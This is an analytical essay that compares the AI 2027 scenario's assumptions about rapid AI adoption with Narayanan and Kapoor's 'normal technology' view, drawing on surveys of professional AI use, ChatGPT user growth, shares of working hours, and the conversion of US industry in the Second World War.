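He writes that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The figure appears to come from a 2024 poll of just over 100 doctors by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) summarises the poll. It accepted only doctors who already used general-purpose chatbots, and 76% of them used the chatbots in clinical decisions, so it can't show what share of all doctors did. In *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, an online survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners, 20% reported using these tools in their clinical work. That sample wasn't random either, but it was open to doctors who had never tried a chatbot.

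The figures showing that AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year come from Clio, which sells software to law firms. According to LawSites' *AI Adoption by Legal Professionals Jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024), the 79% included 34% who had adopted AI minimally, 21% partially, 17% widely and 8% universally. Alexander later describes this as 60% of a profession adopting AI in one year, which is right only if a lawyer who occasionally tries ChatGPT counts as an adopter.

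Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. This matches a survey of leaders and managers by the consultancy EY. Surveys of ordinary staff give much lower figures. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed 2,000 American state and local employees in January 2025 and found that 46% used AI at work, but only 17% used it daily. In Gallup polling from late 2025, reported in Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*, 21% of public-sector workers used AI frequently. That was about twice the share in 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. Alexander was therefore right that use was growing quickly, though his starting figure was too high.

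### What doctors and lawyers use AI for

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that the number of AI users in a risky profession is a poor measure of risky use, because even in medicine most work is mundane. They cited an American Medical Association survey that found a majority of doctors using AI, including for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for help with diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor considered even this use reasonable, because an unreliable AI can still be good at catching mistakes. They would approve of Alexander's habit of asking a chatbot to check his treatment plans.

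The American Medical Association has since repeated its survey. The table combines *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) with the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) and shows the share of doctors who said each use of AI was part of their practice.

| Use of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
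| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visits | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising patients' charts | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| At least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |

The association's headline figures are higher, at 66% for 2024 and 81% for 2026, because they include doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Doctors' use of AI to help with diagnosis has grown slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the share using it to summarise research tripled in little more than a year, and a doctor who reads such a summary before choosing a drug is using AI in a clinical decision, even if the survey labels it differently. The questions are also about a doctor's practice, so they may miss some of the private use that Alexander describes. KEYT reports that specialised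 medical chatbots have become a regular source for many doctors and trainees.

Individual lawyers have taken up AI more than their firms have. In a 2026 survey by the software company 8am, nearly 60% said they used AI daily or several times a week, the ABA Journal reported. Yet 43% of the more than 1,300 respondents said their firm had no AI policy and no plans to write one, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). Most small firms also had not changed their prices in response to AI. In Clio's 2025 survey, as summarised by 2Civility, the share of legal professionals using AI made specifically for law had fallen from 58% to 40%, which suggests they were turning to general chatbots instead.

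This pattern supports Alexander's account of how the tools arrived, and also Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between individuals learning to use a product and organisations changing around it. Their safety argument concerned highly consequential tasks, so a lawyer drafting an email with ChatGPT doesn't contradict it. Their broader forecast, that AI will take decades to transform the economy, also covers ordinary office work, but it depends on how fast firms reorganise, which user counts don't measure.

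### Who pays for the mistake

Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices to keep doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. The Air Canada case, which Narayanan raised in his debate with Kokotajlo, is an example of a company being held liable for what its chatbot said. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The company argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

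The sum was trivial, but an airline's chatbot may repeat the same mistake to thousands of customers, with no employee reading the answers first. A doctor who consults a chatbot, however, was already responsible for her decisions, and she can check the answer before acting on it. In the Sermo poll, 97% of the doctors said they did at least some checking. Liability is therefore likely to slow unsupervised uses of AI much more than the private consultations that make up most of Alexander's evidence.

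Doctors seem to agree that liability matters. In a 2026 survey, they ranked seven regulatory measures that would make them trust and adopt AI, and 31% put clear liability rules first, more than chose any other measure.

Some authorities now let AI act with less supervision. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The state already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

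Prescribing acne creams is much less risky than dealing with sepsis, and the pilot covers only Utah. Its design should be cautious enough for Narayanan and Kapoor. But supervision is reduced after set numbers of patients, and a popular service could reach 500 patients in weeks. If the results are good and other states copy the pilot, safety rules could slow this kind of prescribing by a few years rather than decades.

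### Average, cautious and bold adopters

The story in AI 2027 doesn't depend on most doctors and lawyers changing their work quickly, because Alexander thinks the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models well and don't need a hospital board's permission to use them in research, so the record of sepsis models and bail scores is almost no evidence of how fast these companies will adopt AI.

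Alexander's evidence on government is mixed. He emphasizes reports that officials may have used a chatbot to calculate American tariffs in April 2025, which the government denied. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* is a firmer source. It counts more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 federal agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Many of these are back-office tasks, but others help process benefits or support law enforcement. The count doesn't show how heavily officials rely on AI in each case.

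The two sides have hardly debated military use of AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor left it out of their essay. Alexander points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year before AI 2027 had predicted. The contracts show an intention to use AI, but soldiers and planners may take years to act on it. Still, defence staff in the EY survey reported more regular use of AI than other officials did.

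How much each of these groups matters depends on what one is trying to predict. National productivity depends on the average worker, so a few brilliant users in every hospital would barely change it. Accidents depend much more on the boldest users. One lawyer who files a brief citing invented cases can harm a client and waste a court's time, even if all other lawyers are careful. Automated AI research is similar, since a single company could do it while every hospital was still debating its AI policy. Where a process needs everyone's consent, the most cautious participant determines how fast it moves. For example, lawyers on both sides may prepare a case in half the time but still have to wait for the judge.

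Bold adopters could also push others to adopt AI. A firm that does the same work for half the price would force its competitors to respond. This is probably the best argument that the average firm will follow the boldest. Law firms' prices are largely unchanged, which suggests that this hasn't happened in law yet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition in law to work differently, with each side using AI to produce more arguments and documents for the other side to answer. Lawyers would then adopt AI very quickly, but their clients would gain little from it.

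## ChatGPT's user growth

Law firms have hardly changed their prices, but hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots on their own. The best-known evidence of rapid adoption is the claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022, faster than any app before it. The claim is usually presented as a chart showing that Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix took much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor think this chart may be the most misleading evidence for rapid adoption. Alexander didn't use it in his reply to them, but his remark that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever is part of the same argument. The number of people using AI mostly supports Alexander, while the number of working hours they spend using it mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Both numbers have risen a good deal since the three exchanged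 essays in 2025.

### An estimate from web traffic

The Swiss bank UBS published the figure in a research note on February 1, 2023. It estimated the number of monthly users with data from the web analytics firm Similarweb. According to The Star's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), ChatGPT averaged about 13 million different visitors a day in January, more than twice as many as in December.

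The number of monthly users implied by a daily visitor count depends on how often the same people come back. With 13 million visitors a day, ChatGPT would have had 13 million monthly users if the same people had visited every day, and about 400 million if nobody had ever returned. A total of 100 million implies that the average user visited on about four days that month, which suggests that people were trying ChatGPT out more than relying on it.

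*Fastest-growing consumer app in history* (Bhaimiya) reports UBS's comparison of how long apps took to reach 100 million monthly users: two months for ChatGPT, nine months for TikTok, two and a half years for Instagram and four and a half years for Spotify. Monthly counts include anyone who opened the app once in a month. OpenAI's own announcements use weekly users, a stricter measure on which ChatGPT took about a year to reach 100 million, according to a timeline by the Korean journalist 문 (2026) in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. A chart of weekly users would show a slower start for ChatGPT, although the other apps would take longer too.

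### What the chart compared

In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the other apps on the chart faced obstacles to early growth that ChatGPT did not. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until a user's friends join, so they tend to start slowly. Spotify initially required an invitation. Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free from the first day, without needing friends to join.

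Narayanan and Kapoor add that other apps have grown as fast or faster, and name Pokémon Go and Threads. Epoch AI, a research group much more impressed by AI's spread, lists the same two as the most plausible exceptions in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It notes that the Pokémon Go record counts downloads, which are easier to collect than active users. Threads had the advantage of Instagram's existing users, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it still turned out to be something of a dud. The Instagram figure they find most impressive is its first million users in two and a half months of 2010, when phone connections were slow and the app ran only on iPhones.

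The comparison with Facebook is unfair as a measure of how much people wanted ChatGPT. But a forecast of how fast AI will spread should take into account how easy ChatGPT was to adopt. A free tool that is useful to one person alone spreads faster than one that requires a circle of friends or a new machine, and later AI products will often have the same advantage.

Their more important objection is that publicity around ChatGPT was intense, so the chart mostly counts people who will try any app that others are talking about. Two months is also too short for users to rearrange their work around a new tool, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay. As an example of how far use can lag behind access, they mention ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after the first of these came out, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given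 day.

That example also shows how quickly such a delay can end. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it included an automatic model switch, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Most users had apparently never learned what the menu of models was for, and the switch meant they no longer had to. A company can change a menu much more easily than it can change how a hospital divides work among its staff.

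### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million users to 200 million a year later, so its growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. The table shows the number of users since then. Most of the dates come from 문's timeline, but the date for 500 million comes from Epoch AI and the date for 300 million from an academic survey of AI use discussed below. The latest figure, which OpenAI announced on September 29, 2026, comes from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

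| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 25 million |
| April 2025 | 500 million | 50 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 25 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |

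The monthly gains are rough, because companies announce round numbers when it suits them. 문 also dates the 500 million to August 2025, four months later than Epoch AI does, which would change the monthly gains. But the slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor described was real. If anything, they understated it, since Epoch AI puts the total at only 110 million in January 2024, a year after the UBS estimate.

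The slowdown had ended long before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about it in September 2025, when ChatGPT had at least 500 million weekly users. They complained that the chart conveniently stopped after two months, but they ended their own account at 200 million, just before the fastest growth began.

Growth slowed a second time in the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). It was about seven months late, partly because of competition from Google and Anthropic. ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time in June 2026 (Hale 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The number of people using any chatbot has therefore probably grown faster than the table suggests.

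Even with both slowdowns, ChatGPT reached a billion users in three years and eight months. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time at six years, and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts it at eight and a half, counted from launch day. Facebook's need for a network of friends explains less of this gap than of the gap in the first two months, because a network that already has hundreds of millions of members helps to attract the rest. ChatGPT's later growth doesn't fit the idea, reasonable in 2023, that its early growth came mainly from curiosity.

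### A few percent of working hours

A technology can have a billion users who each use it very little. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay made this point by citing a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The survey comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). They questioned about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online, modelled the survey on the one the US government uses to measure employment, and weighted the answers to match the population. Of these adults, 39.4% used generative AI at work or elsewhere, and 32% had used it in the past week. Among people with jobs, 28% used it for work, and about 11% had done so every working day of the past week.

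The online panel might have attracted people who like technology, but this bias seems small. The online survey found that 29% of adults under 65 had tried ChatGPT, compared with 27% in a Pew Research Center survey earlier that year, which recruited people by postal address and included those without internet access.

To estimate hours, Bick and colleagues asked people on how many days they had used AI for work and whether they had used it for less than 15 minutes a day, up to an hour, or longer. These answers give only a range. Suppose a woman who works 40 hours over five days says she used AI on some days, for between 15 minutes and an hour each time. She could have used it for as little as 15 minutes on one day, which is 0.6% of her week, or as much as 59 minutes on each of four days, which is almost 10%. The economists added up the low and high figures for all workers, counting zero hours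 for the 76% who hadn't used AI at work that week, and got the range of 0.5 to 3.5%.

They then multiplied these shares by 25% to estimate the effect on productivity:

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%

3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

The 25% is the extra output per hour of assisted work, and is roughly the median result of five studies, which ranged from 14 to 56%. A worker who produces 25% more per hour finishes the same job in 20% less time, not 25%. Bick and colleagues called the calculation extremely speculative. Workers probably use AI first where it helps most, so later hours might bring smaller gains, but the tools might also improve.

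Bick and colleagues have since raised the range, even for 2024. In a February 2025 revision, they combined the August survey with one from November and put the share of hours at 1 to 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared two months later with the older range. A later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 1 to 7% of hours, and 45% of adults instead of 40%, for late 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds, since even 7% is a small share, but the upper limit they quoted was half the current one.

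The economists have repeated the survey every quarter, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises the trend with single estimates rather than ranges. From the second half of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who used AI for work in a given week rose from 28% to 39%. The share of total working hours in which workers used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The share of hours grew by about half and the share of users by about two fifths, so the average user now spends slightly more time with AI.

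If the share of hours kept growing at this rate, it would double in just under three years and reach half of all working time around 2034. This extrapolation is not very reliable because it uses less than two years of data. In their first paper, Bick and colleagues suggested that the figures would double within a decade if AI followed the path of earlier technologies. The 2034 date is earlier than "decades" suggests and much later than the AI 2027 scenario. It also concerns only how much people use AI, and they could use it for half the working day in firms that had not otherwise changed.

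Workers also estimate how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. By these estimates, AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6%. That is about a third of the time people spent using it, a higher ratio than in most of the five studies, but people are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* warns that such savings may not appear in productivity statistics right away. An employee who finishes a report an hour early produces nothing extra unless that hour is used for other work.

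### Minutes and money

In a post on the AI Futures Project blog, Alexander replied to the original figures. He doubted that time spent using a technology is a good measure of how much it changes things, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He also thought that a chatbot could have produced the American tariff rates of April 2025 in one session.

Both examples are valid. A few minutes of shopping lead to hours of work in warehouses and delivery vans, and a tariff affects millions of people who never used the chatbot. Few of the emails and summaries that people write with AI have consequences like these, so hours of use are a reasonable guide to how far work has changed in the average office, though a poor one for a head of government or an AI company.

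Neither side mentioned that the hours figure also leaves out the time AI agents spend working on their own. In the survey, workers report how long they spend using AI. If an agent works through the night on a task that took its user two minutes to describe, the survey records two minutes. The more work people delegate this way, the more the figure will understate what AI does.

Alexander suggested money as a simpler measure, on the grounds that people pay for what matters to them, and said that spending on AI was growing at a historic rate. Epoch AI's figures, which run to 2025, agree on the total. The leading AI companies' combined annual revenue grew more than tenfold in about two years. But most of ChatGPT's new users were not paying:

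| Date | Paying users | All users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |

Epoch AI adds that free users mostly got weaker models or strict limits on the better ones. So perhaps 20 million of the 500 million users had regular access to OpenAI's best models.

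Businesses account for a growing share of demand. Data from Ramp, a corporate credit card issuer, suggested in 2025 that nearly 40% of American businesses paid for an AI product, though Ramp's customers may be quicker than most to adopt new products. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had more than two million business customers, according to 문. Spending includes the work agents do overnight, which hours of use leave out. However, it also includes trials that companies later abandon, and it excludes the benefits to free users.

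A third measure is how much text the models process. OpenAI's chief executive said in October 2024 that this volume had grown 50-fold in eleven months, while the number of ChatGPT users had grown perhaps threefold. Epoch AI concludes that the volume per user may have grown up to 20-fold. Longer answers could explain some of that growth without people relying on the models more. Still, the growth suggests that the small rise in minutes per user doesn't capture the whole change.

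### "The lowest they will ever be"

After listing his figures on doctors, lawyers and programmers, Alexander wrote that these numbers were all "the lowest they will ever be". Broader surveys of doctors and public employees showed that some of his figures were too high. But he was predicting that the numbers would rise, and the quarterly survey is a good test of that because its questions stay the same.

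National adoption figures have only risen so far. The survey reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of adults used generative AI, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. By May 2026 the share had risen another seven points in nine months, almost exactly the same pace, to 62%, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers. The share of managers who use AI for work rose faster, from 50% to 72% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

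AI use has grown less steadily within smaller groups. Scientists used AI for 3.9% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2025, then 3.2%, 6.1%, 12.7% and, most recently, 10.1% (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, 2026). Few scientists take part in each survey, so the two declines may be due to chance. Lawyers' use of specialised legal AI also fell in 2025, apparently because they preferred general chatbots. Alexander's "ever" is therefore too strong if applied literally to any single tool or profession, but he was right about AI use as a whole.

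This supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Factories' use of electric motors also rose in every decade from the 1880s, yet their adoption was slow.

### The personal computer and the internet

Bick and colleagues chose their questions to compare AI with earlier technologies. In 1984 the US government's employment survey had asked Americans whether they used a computer for their job or at home, and they copied the wording for AI. They counted each technology's years from its first mass-market product. The count for the personal computer starts with the IBM PC in August 1981. The count for the internet starts in April 1995, when the US government opened its main network to commercial traffic, and the count for AI starts with the release of ChatGPT.

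The table combines their results with the 2026 figures. Those for private use come from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026).

| | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early share of people using it | 20% after 3 years | 20% after 2 years | 45% after 2 years |
| Later share of people using it | 70% after 22 years | 60% after 7 years | 62% after 3½ years |
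| Share of workers using it for their job | 25% after 3 years | No separate figure | 33% after 2 years, 45% after 3½ |
| Share using it outside work | 5% after 3 years | No separate figure | 55% after 3½ years |
| What a beginner had to buy | An expensive machine | A modem and a subscription | Nothing |
| Share of working hours | No figure | No figure | 6.3% after 3½ years |

By number of users, AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet and several times as fast as the personal computer. AI's lead over the computer is much smaller at work than at home. In their first paper, Bick and colleagues found that AI and computers had spread through workplaces at about the same rate, but AI was clearly ahead only in the revised figures.

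The choice of starting dates matters less than one might fear. Three popular home computers came out in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer look slower still. One could also start AI's clock earlier, with OpenAI's GPT-3, but as Epoch AI notes, that adds only two years. (Bick and colleagues disclose that they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.)

Cost makes a bigger difference. A household had to want a computer quite badly to buy one in 1984, whereas someone with only a passing interest in AI can try ChatGPT for free. Most people also already had the equipment they needed. By 2022, 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access, and ChatGPT could not have grown as it did without the decades people had spent buying computers, phones and connections. The comparison is therefore a weaker measure of how much people value AI, but it is no worse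 as a guide to how fast AI will spread, because people will already have the same equipment when the next AI product is released.

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in their essay, writing that AI adoption may well have been much slower than that of the personal computer, depending on the measure. They were thinking of intensity of use. A secretary who got a word processor in 1984 may have spent most of the day using it, while the typical AI user in 2024 spent less than an hour on AI on the days she used it. The suggestion is fair, but the 1984 survey recorded only whether people used a computer, so confirming that computers took up a larger share of working hours would require another source from the time.

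Epoch AI compared generative AI with a longer history of household technologies, from electricity to the microwave. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six, but newer technologies have generally needed less time. If that trend had continued to 2022, a new technology would have needed about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 12 years to reach half. About 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within two years of its release, and more than half of working-age adults used generative AI within three. Epoch AI had to leave out technologies that never reached 70%, so its trend covers only successful ones, and it compares households with individuals. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why generative AI reached half of working-age adults about nine years ahead of the trend.

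Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), while about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because most firms are small and a company with three employees counts as much in the first figure as one with 30,000. But some employees clearly use AI before their firm officially does, as Alexander argued.

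He added that they often do so against company policy, but the 2024 survey suggests otherwise. About 27% of workers said that their employer encouraged them to use AI. Of these, 83% used it, compared with 7% of other workers, so about four fifths of the people who used AI at work had an employer who encouraged it. Keen users may be more likely to notice encouragement, and some employers may have started encouraging AI because their staff already used it. Even so, secret use seems to have been a small part of the total, and employers' decisions probably matter more than Alexander's account of chatbots bypassing institutions suggests.

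### An ordinary process

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel wrote that adoption patterns to date had been "totally normal, and boring even". He wrote this in his introduction to the text of a talk he had given at a conference of historians the week before, and his title is a tribute to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In the talk, he drew on decades of sociological research that describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype persuades some people to experiment, and early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use, and they drop whatever doesn't work for them. When a manager orders staff to use a tool, the manager decides whether to adopt it.

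Vinsel is not sceptical of the tools themselves, and said historians already know that AI is useful in their research. His argument also fits the most detailed evidence on what people do with AI at work. For the working paper behind Equitable Growth's summary, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI. They call the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only about 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using AI for them. The highest share is 61%, for reading documents for technical information.

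People with the same occupation and tasks therefore differ greatly in whether they use AI, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience seems to explain more. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs give them good reasons to use it are also more likely to use it at home. Learning to use AI may take effort at first and then help in one area after another, which is roughly what Vinsel would expect.

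Some of the remaining gaps between predicted and actual AI use have less to do with learning. One common prediction based on job tasks put use among medical secretaries at 61%, but only 17% use AI. They handle confidential records, and more practice with chatbots wouldn't change the privacy rules.

Vinsel's claim that most people are slow to adopt new technologies is harder to reconcile with the 62% of working-age Americans who were using generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. People can learn from each other in the usual way and still do so quickly if the tool is free and works on a phone they already own.

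## American industry in the Second World War

People can use a chatbot without building a factory first, so ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence of how fast AI could change mining, manufacturing or construction. For those industries, AI 2027 draws on the United States in the early 1940s, when manufacturers switched from making cars to making bombers. In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo said that the scenario's headline figure for 2028 was based on this kind of wartime conversion. He cut the wartime period to a third or a fifth of its length because he expected superintelligent managers to outperform the best human ones, much as SpaceX outperforms Boeing. The history is solid evidence that a rich country can redirect much of its industry in two to four years, but the reduction to about one year is a guess.

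### What AI 2027 takes from the war

In the 2028 chapter of *AI 2027*, America and China set up special economic zones where an AI plans production and the usual rules don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay, and the AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories to its designs. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

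In the plan described in an appendix to *AI 2027*, the AI first converts existing factories to make robots. The robots then help build better factories, which make more advanced robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one. Wartime conversion is the model for the first step only. According to a footnote, conversion in the story goes about five times faster than it did in the war. The footnote describes this as a reasonable guess that takes bottlenecks into account, but a very uncertain one.

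In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander also doubted the scenario's assumption that if the bureaucrats of the 1940s needed three years, superintelligence needs one. He said his doubts rested only on "vague heuristics", and he deferred to Kokotajlo and the other forecasters, who had studied the question more closely.

### From cars to bombers

In May 1940, as Germany was invading France, President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. Ethan Ilzetzki recounts in *Learning by Necessity* (2023) that two leading economists of the time estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. American factories built nearly twice that number in 1944 alone.

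The table gives rounded figures for military aircraft and passenger cars. The last column, from the economic historian Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), shows how much government-owned plant and equipment added to what private manufacturers owned.

| Year | Military aircraft built | Passenger cars built | Addition from government-owned plant |
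|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,000 | 2.9 million | |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 3.7 million | |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.8 million | 8% |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 220,000 | 27% |
| 1943 | 86,000 | About 100 | 41% |
| 1944 | 96,000 | About 600 | 50% |

The number of aircraft built roughly tripled in 1940 and again in 1941, but grew by only about 12% in 1944. These figures understate the growth in output because the later planes were larger. Car makers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, on government orders, and did not resume until 1945.

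Most of this happened after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to Field, the country had by then built only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft it would produce between 1940 and the end of the war, and had spent barely 5% of what it would spend on defence. Economic mobilisation peaked in November 1943, less than two years later.

The best-known factory is Willow Run in Michigan, which Ford ran for the government. Ford broke ground in spring 1941. The plant was at first supposed to make only parts of the B-24 bomber, which two aircraft companies would assemble elsewhere. That arrangement worked badly, and in October 1941 Ford got permission to build whole planes. Production began in summer 1942. By the end of the year Ford had completed fewer than 60 bombers, and people were calling the plant "Will It Run?" The plant reached a bomber an hour in 1944,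 about three years after the government's original request.

So the plant needed roughly half of its three years to start production and the other half to get good at it. Many car factories did become plane and tank factories during the war, as AI 2027 describes, but this plant, the most famous example, was a second factory that a car company built next to farmland. By 1944, government plants had added capital equal to half of private manufacturing capital, so a large part of the conversion was new construction.

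### What made it possible

Alexander attributes Willow Run's speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. The money and government support extended to the whole aircraft industry. Ilzetzki explains that under most contracts the government repaid a manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. By the end of the war the law limited this margin to 4%, so the contracts were not very profitable. But a company that expanded ran little risk of being left with planes it could not sell.

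The government also allocated resources. The War Production Board set the overall plan, a special agency in Ohio managed the supply of airframes, engines and propellers, and officials froze wages at March 1942 levels. Ending car production freed workers, steel and factory space more quickly than any contract could have created them.

Idle capacity mattered mainly at the start. Unemployment was still high in 1940, so manufacturers could expand by hiring unemployed people. By the time the United States entered the war, the economy was close to full employment, although economists dispute the exact rate. The largest increases in aircraft output therefore came when little slack was left, and civilians had to go without other goods. This makes the precedent somewhat more useful for the argument in AI 2027, since car factories in 2028 would presumably be busy too.

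The manufacturers also knew what to build. Consolidated Aircraft had designed the B-24 and flown it in 1939, before anyone asked Ford to produce it. The First World War shows how much this helped. In 1917 Congress voted $640 million for aircraft. Car companies joined the effort, but American firms had no modern combat planes of their own. No American-designed combat plane had fought over the Western Front by the time the war ended, 19 months after the United States entered it.

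The failure of 1917 also shows the risk of forecasting from a single build-up. Field counts five major American defence build-ups in the twentieth century: the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the Reagan years. AI 2027 bases its speed on the most impressive of them, the Second World War. Kokotajlo justifies this by saying he expects governments to be about as determined as they were in 1942, but the 1917 programme did not fail for lack of determination.

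Robots fall somewhere between the bombers of 1941 and the fighters of 1917. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts current output at about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year, though most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Extending recent trends would give about 75 million humanoid robots by 2031, a projection Epoch AI considers much more speculative than those for the other types. In AI 2027, superintelligences design the robots that don't exist yet. If they can do this quickly, they would be in Ford's position, but we can't estimate from the war how long the design work would take.

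### From four years to one

Kokotajlo didn't say in the debate how long he took the wartime conversion to have lasted. If it was about four years, his calculation is:

4 years ÷ 3 = 1.3 years

4 years ÷ 5 = 0.8 years

Only the four years come from history, and even they depend on when one starts counting.

| Period | Length | Divided by 3 | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of war in Europe to the peak of mobilisation | 4.2 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
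| Roosevelt's 50,000-plane goal to the peak | 3.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Request to Ford to a bomber an hour | 3 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| Pearl Harbor to the peak | 1.9 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

All these results are consistent with "about a year" or less, so an error in the wartime dates would not change the forecast much. Even with no speed-up, a conversion of two to four years would be far faster than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so the assumption of wartime conditions is at least as important as the assumption about superintelligent managers.

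The wartime economy is harder to match with the outcome Kokotajlo forecasts, which is an economy that could keep growing without human involvement. In November 1943 the American economy was making different things, but people still did the work, and well over half of manufacturing still went to goods other than munitions. This difference remains whichever years of the war are counted.

He had applied the comparison to robots in January 2025, in a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*. He guessed that if the world treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a war, people could raise production from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. With superintelligence in charge, he thought it would take about one year. That is an increase by a factor of 100,000, whereas American aircraft output rose by a factor of about 48 between 1939 and 1944, which would take robot production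 from 10,000 a year to about 480,000. A reply to his comment made a milder version of this point, that growing tenfold every year for five years was faster than wartime growth had been.

A better argument for large numbers starts with the factories that already exist. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, multiplies the world's output of 90 million cars a year by 1,500 kg each to get 135 billion kg. If factories could turn that capacity into robots weighing 80 kg, at half the efficiency, they could make:

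135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

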